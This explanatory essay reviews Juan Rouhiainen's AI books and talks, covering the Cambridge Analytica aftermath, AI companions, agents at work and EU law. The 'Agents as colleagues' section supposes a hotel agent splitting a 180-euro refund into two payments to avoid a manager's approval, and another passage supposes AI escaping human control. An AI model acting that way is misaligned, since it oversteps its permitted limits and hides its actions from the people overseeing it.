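Rouhiainen blames Facebook, as he had in 2018. Facebook was the company that could have stopped the collection early, but Kogan and SCL then made their own choices, and SCL's conduct got worse as the investigation went on. In April 2017 its director, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that SCL had destroyed all the data, although the ICO later found that staff had been unsure how well the deletion had worked. SCL also drew up plans to move its data abroad, out of the regulator's reach, but stopped trading before it could carry them out.

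Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a fine of 5 billion dollars for Facebook in July 2019. In the UK, the ICO fined Facebook 500,000 pounds, the most it could impose under the law in force when the app was running. That was at most 50 pence for each of the million or more people affected in the UK. The GDPR later raised the limit to 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

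SCL Elections, part of the group, paid 18,000 pounds for ignoring an order from the ICO. Nix is barred from running a British company for seven years. Cambridge Analytica and SCL both collapsed but, according to *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023), reportedly re-emerged as a new consultancy, Emerdata.

The case also shows how little people could have done to protect their own data. The app's users could have refused its request, and their friends could have changed a privacy setting if they had known that it mattered. But for every person who agreed to the app, up to 289 others made no decision about it. MyData's idea of personal control could help them only if a law made companies ask each person separately. Similarly, a student can decline to use a university's chatbot, but only the university can decide not to use everyone's questions to predict who will drop out.

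## The 2026 book and his advice to master AI

In its description of Rouhiainen's newest book, *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti*, Alienta warns that people who do not master AI will be left behind. It offers 101 strategies that it says will make the difference between leading the change and being replaced. This is sales copy, and the wording may be the publisher's rather than Rouhiainen's. The title could also be read as a warning about machines that escape human control, or about companies that use personal data to steer people, as Cambridge Analytica tried to do, but Alienta does not use it in either sense.

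### What the title threatens

If AI escaped human control, it would pursue goals that nobody intended, and nobody could stop it. Everyone would be in danger, including people who use tools such as ChatGPT very well. In Alienta's version, AI does what its users want, and the danger to a worker comes from colleagues and competitors who use it better. A training course can help with that, but preventing a loss of control takes safety research, testing and law.

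The promise is too strong even as career advice, because mastering AI does not guarantee anyone a job. Suppose ten people at a hotel group each answer 100 booking enquiries a day, and after mastering AI each can answer 200. If the group still receives 1,000 enquiries a day, it needs only five people. It might keep all ten if faster answers bring in more guests, but that depends on demand and on the employer.

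Beatriz Heras of Spain's Instituto Tecnológico Hotelero (ITH) was hopeful about the job market at the institute's hotel technology conference in Madrid in June 2026, where Rouhiainen also spoke. According to Alimarket's *La IA, cada vez más presente en el sector turístico* (2026), she said that 22 percent of jobs would have to be reinvented by 2030 and that 170 million new ones would appear. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* contains the same two figures, along with a forecast that 92 million jobs would disappear. The net gain is still large, but some people who lose their jobs may not be able to do the new ones.

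The speaker agency A-Speakers takes the opposite tone from Alienta. It promises that Rouhiainen's talk on careers will move audiences from fear to readiness and lead them to see AI "not as a threat, but as a catalyst". The book's title raises the fear that the talk is meant to calm, and both are ways of selling his training.

### The six themes

In his 2018 book, Rouhiainen looked three to ten years ahead. Alienta presents his 2026 book as a guide to changes that have already begun, and lists six of them.

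| Theme | Alienta's description | Does it treat this as a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere | AI becomes invisible infrastructure, and people ask where they do *not* use it | No |
| AI agents | Agents become teammates, and readers decide how many they need to manage | No |
| AI companions | AI knows people, listens to them and keeps them constant company | Yes, it asks what people lose |
| Humanoid robots | Robots watch a video, copy the task and improve | No |
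| Pay by results | Contracts measure output produced with AI instead of hours | Partly, since working without AI gets harder |
| Health and teaching | AI finds health problems before humans do and teaches at each learner's pace | No |

The first theme fits poorly with the title, because people can hardly master a technology they do not notice. For example, a guest who does not know that software set the room price cannot ask how it did so.

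Pay by results is attractive to people who work for themselves. Suppose a translator charges 40 euros an hour and earns 400 euros for a ten-hour job. With AI she finishes in four hours. If she charges by the hour she earns 160 euros, but if she charges for the result she keeps the full 400, at least until competitors with the same tools lower their prices. She also takes on a new risk, because the client is paying for a correct translation and she has to fix the AI's mistakes. Employees face a different problem if their employer uses AI to measure their output. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk.

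Alienta makes robot learning sound easier than it is. A video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it grips, so a robot usually also needs practice or demonstrations in which a person guides its movements. A robot that learns by watching needs cameras wherever it works. In 2018 Rouhiainen expected household robots to sell more slowly because people would fear that the robots might record private conversations. A robot that films the home gives buyers more reason to hesitate.

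Like his 2019 article on universities, the promises about health and teaching raise the issue that personalised services need detailed personal records. Finding a disease early helps only if early treatment works better than later treatment and false alarms do not frighten too many healthy people.

### AI companions

Alienta's clearest warning is its question about what people lose when "the perfect relationship" is artificial. The title also fits this subject best, since a person can come to depend on an artificial companion without losing a job or meeting a dangerous machine. In 2018, Rouhiainen had already listed loneliness among the challenges of AI and asked how to preserve people's social skills.

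One possible answer is practice in handling difficulty with other people. A friend gets tired, disagrees and needs help in return, and people learn patience and compromise from this. A companion designed to please gives no such practice. Another possible answer is privacy. To "know" its user, a companion has to store or process what that person confides, which may include health, sex and family quarrels. A human friend hears these things too, but the business running a companion earns more when conversations last longer.

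If people with AI companions turned out to be lonelier than others, the companions might be making them lonelier by taking time away from friends, or lonely people might be more likely to try them, or both. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or randomly assign some of them to use a companion, to separate the two explanations.

The law covers only part of the problem. The EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. That protects people from deception, but someone with an AI companion usually knows it is a machine and may grow attached anyway. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that pressed a lonely user to keep paying might break that rule, but one that was just pleasant company would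 not.

### Agents as colleagues

Alienta writes that AI agents are no longer tools but teammates, and asks readers how many digital workers they need to manage. Agents need the same supervision as human staff, which means a manager has to decide what each one may do without asking, check its work and answer for its mistakes.

An agent may follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, a hotel might let an agent refund guests up to 100 euros and require a manager's approval above that. An agent that works around restrictions might split a 180-euro refund into two payments. Each payment would look correct, and the manager might never hear of it.

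Even a low rate of such behaviour adds up when an agent works all day. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule in each task, independently of the others, the chance that it breaks a rule at least once in 50 tasks is about 40 percent. A business should therefore decide which agent to use and what permissions to give it before deciding how many to use.

Rouhiainen sounded more careful than his publisher at the ITH conference in June. In his talk on agents for hotels, he said AI could act as another worker and help with a shortage of skilled staff, rising costs, and dependence on online travel agencies (booking sites that charge hotels commission). But he said the real value lay in the skills, apps and assistants available to people, not in the agents themselves. Fitur's *AI and automation boost hotel efficiency* (2026) and Alimarket report this in almost the same words, probably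 from the same press release, and neither gives his reasons.

His distinction makes sense for safety as well as for business. An assistant can draft a reply to an angry guest and leave the receptionist to send it, so a person can catch a mistake before the guest sees it. An agent that sends the reply and pays compensation saves more time, but a person finds any mistake afterwards, if at all. In 2018 Rouhiainen wanted every robot to have an ethical black box. One would be useful here too, because a complete record of what an agent did would let the manager in the earlier example find the two payments.

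### Privacy, company power and law since 2023

Rouhiainen published *ChatGPT*, his guide to the tool, in July 2024. The book covers industries, business processes, prompts, images, data analysis, custom assistants and strategy, and none of its ten chapter titles refers to privacy, law or risk. Privacy matters most in the chapter on data analysis. A hotel manager who uploads a guest list to find out who comes back each summer is sharing names, dates and perhaps dietary or medical requests with an outside company. The manager could often get the same answer after removing the names and notes, a practical tip that suits a book of 101 items.

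The book's publicity does mention ethics. NetGalley's *CHATGPT* (2024) lists ethical considerations and responsible use among the topics for readers who build their own assistants with ChatGPT. A reader quoted in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* also says Rouhiainen argues that business users need to understand ChatGPT's biases. That would be a change from 2018, when he wrote about machines' low error rates and hardly mentioned bias, but one sentence from a reader who received a free copy is weak evidence.

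Another reviewer warned that the guide would be out of date by 2026. That was a fair prediction, since the book spends a whole chapter on DALL·E 3, an image generator from 2023, while advice on what not to upload would have stayed useful longer.

Superintelligence, which Rouhiainen had already set aside in 2018, does not appear in Alienta's description of the 2026 book or in the talks that A-Speakers advertises. The agency says his talks on generative AI focus on "realistic applications that work today, not future promises", which is a reasonable focus for an hour-long talk to a company.

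Alimarket reports that another speaker at the ITH conference, Rafael Pérez of the communications firm LLYC, raised the power of AI companies. He said travellers were moving from searching and comparing on many websites to a conversation in a single place, where AI has great power to recommend. Hotels therefore have to ask how to become more visible to it. This complicates Rouhiainen's suggestion that AI can help hotels depend less on booking sites, because a hotel that avoids paying their commission may end up depending on the company whose chatbot recommends it. Rouhiainen had warned against that kind of dependence on large companies' AI in 2018.

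A session called "Am I doing something illegal?" dealt with regulation and liability, but Alimarket does not name Rouhiainen among its speakers. Juan Luis de Lucas, who runs Madrid's Hotel Claridge, recommended common sense and a basic knowledge of image rights, intellectual property and the use of data. Raúl Rubio, a technology lawyer at Pérez-Llorca, advised hotels, especially small ones, to choose a supplier that keeps them out of legal trouble and prevents security breaches. A good supplier helps but cannot take over all the responsibility, because the EU AI Act places duties on organisations that use AI systems as well as on their suppliers, and the GDPR makes a hotel responsible for its guests' data, just as it makes a university responsible for its students' data.
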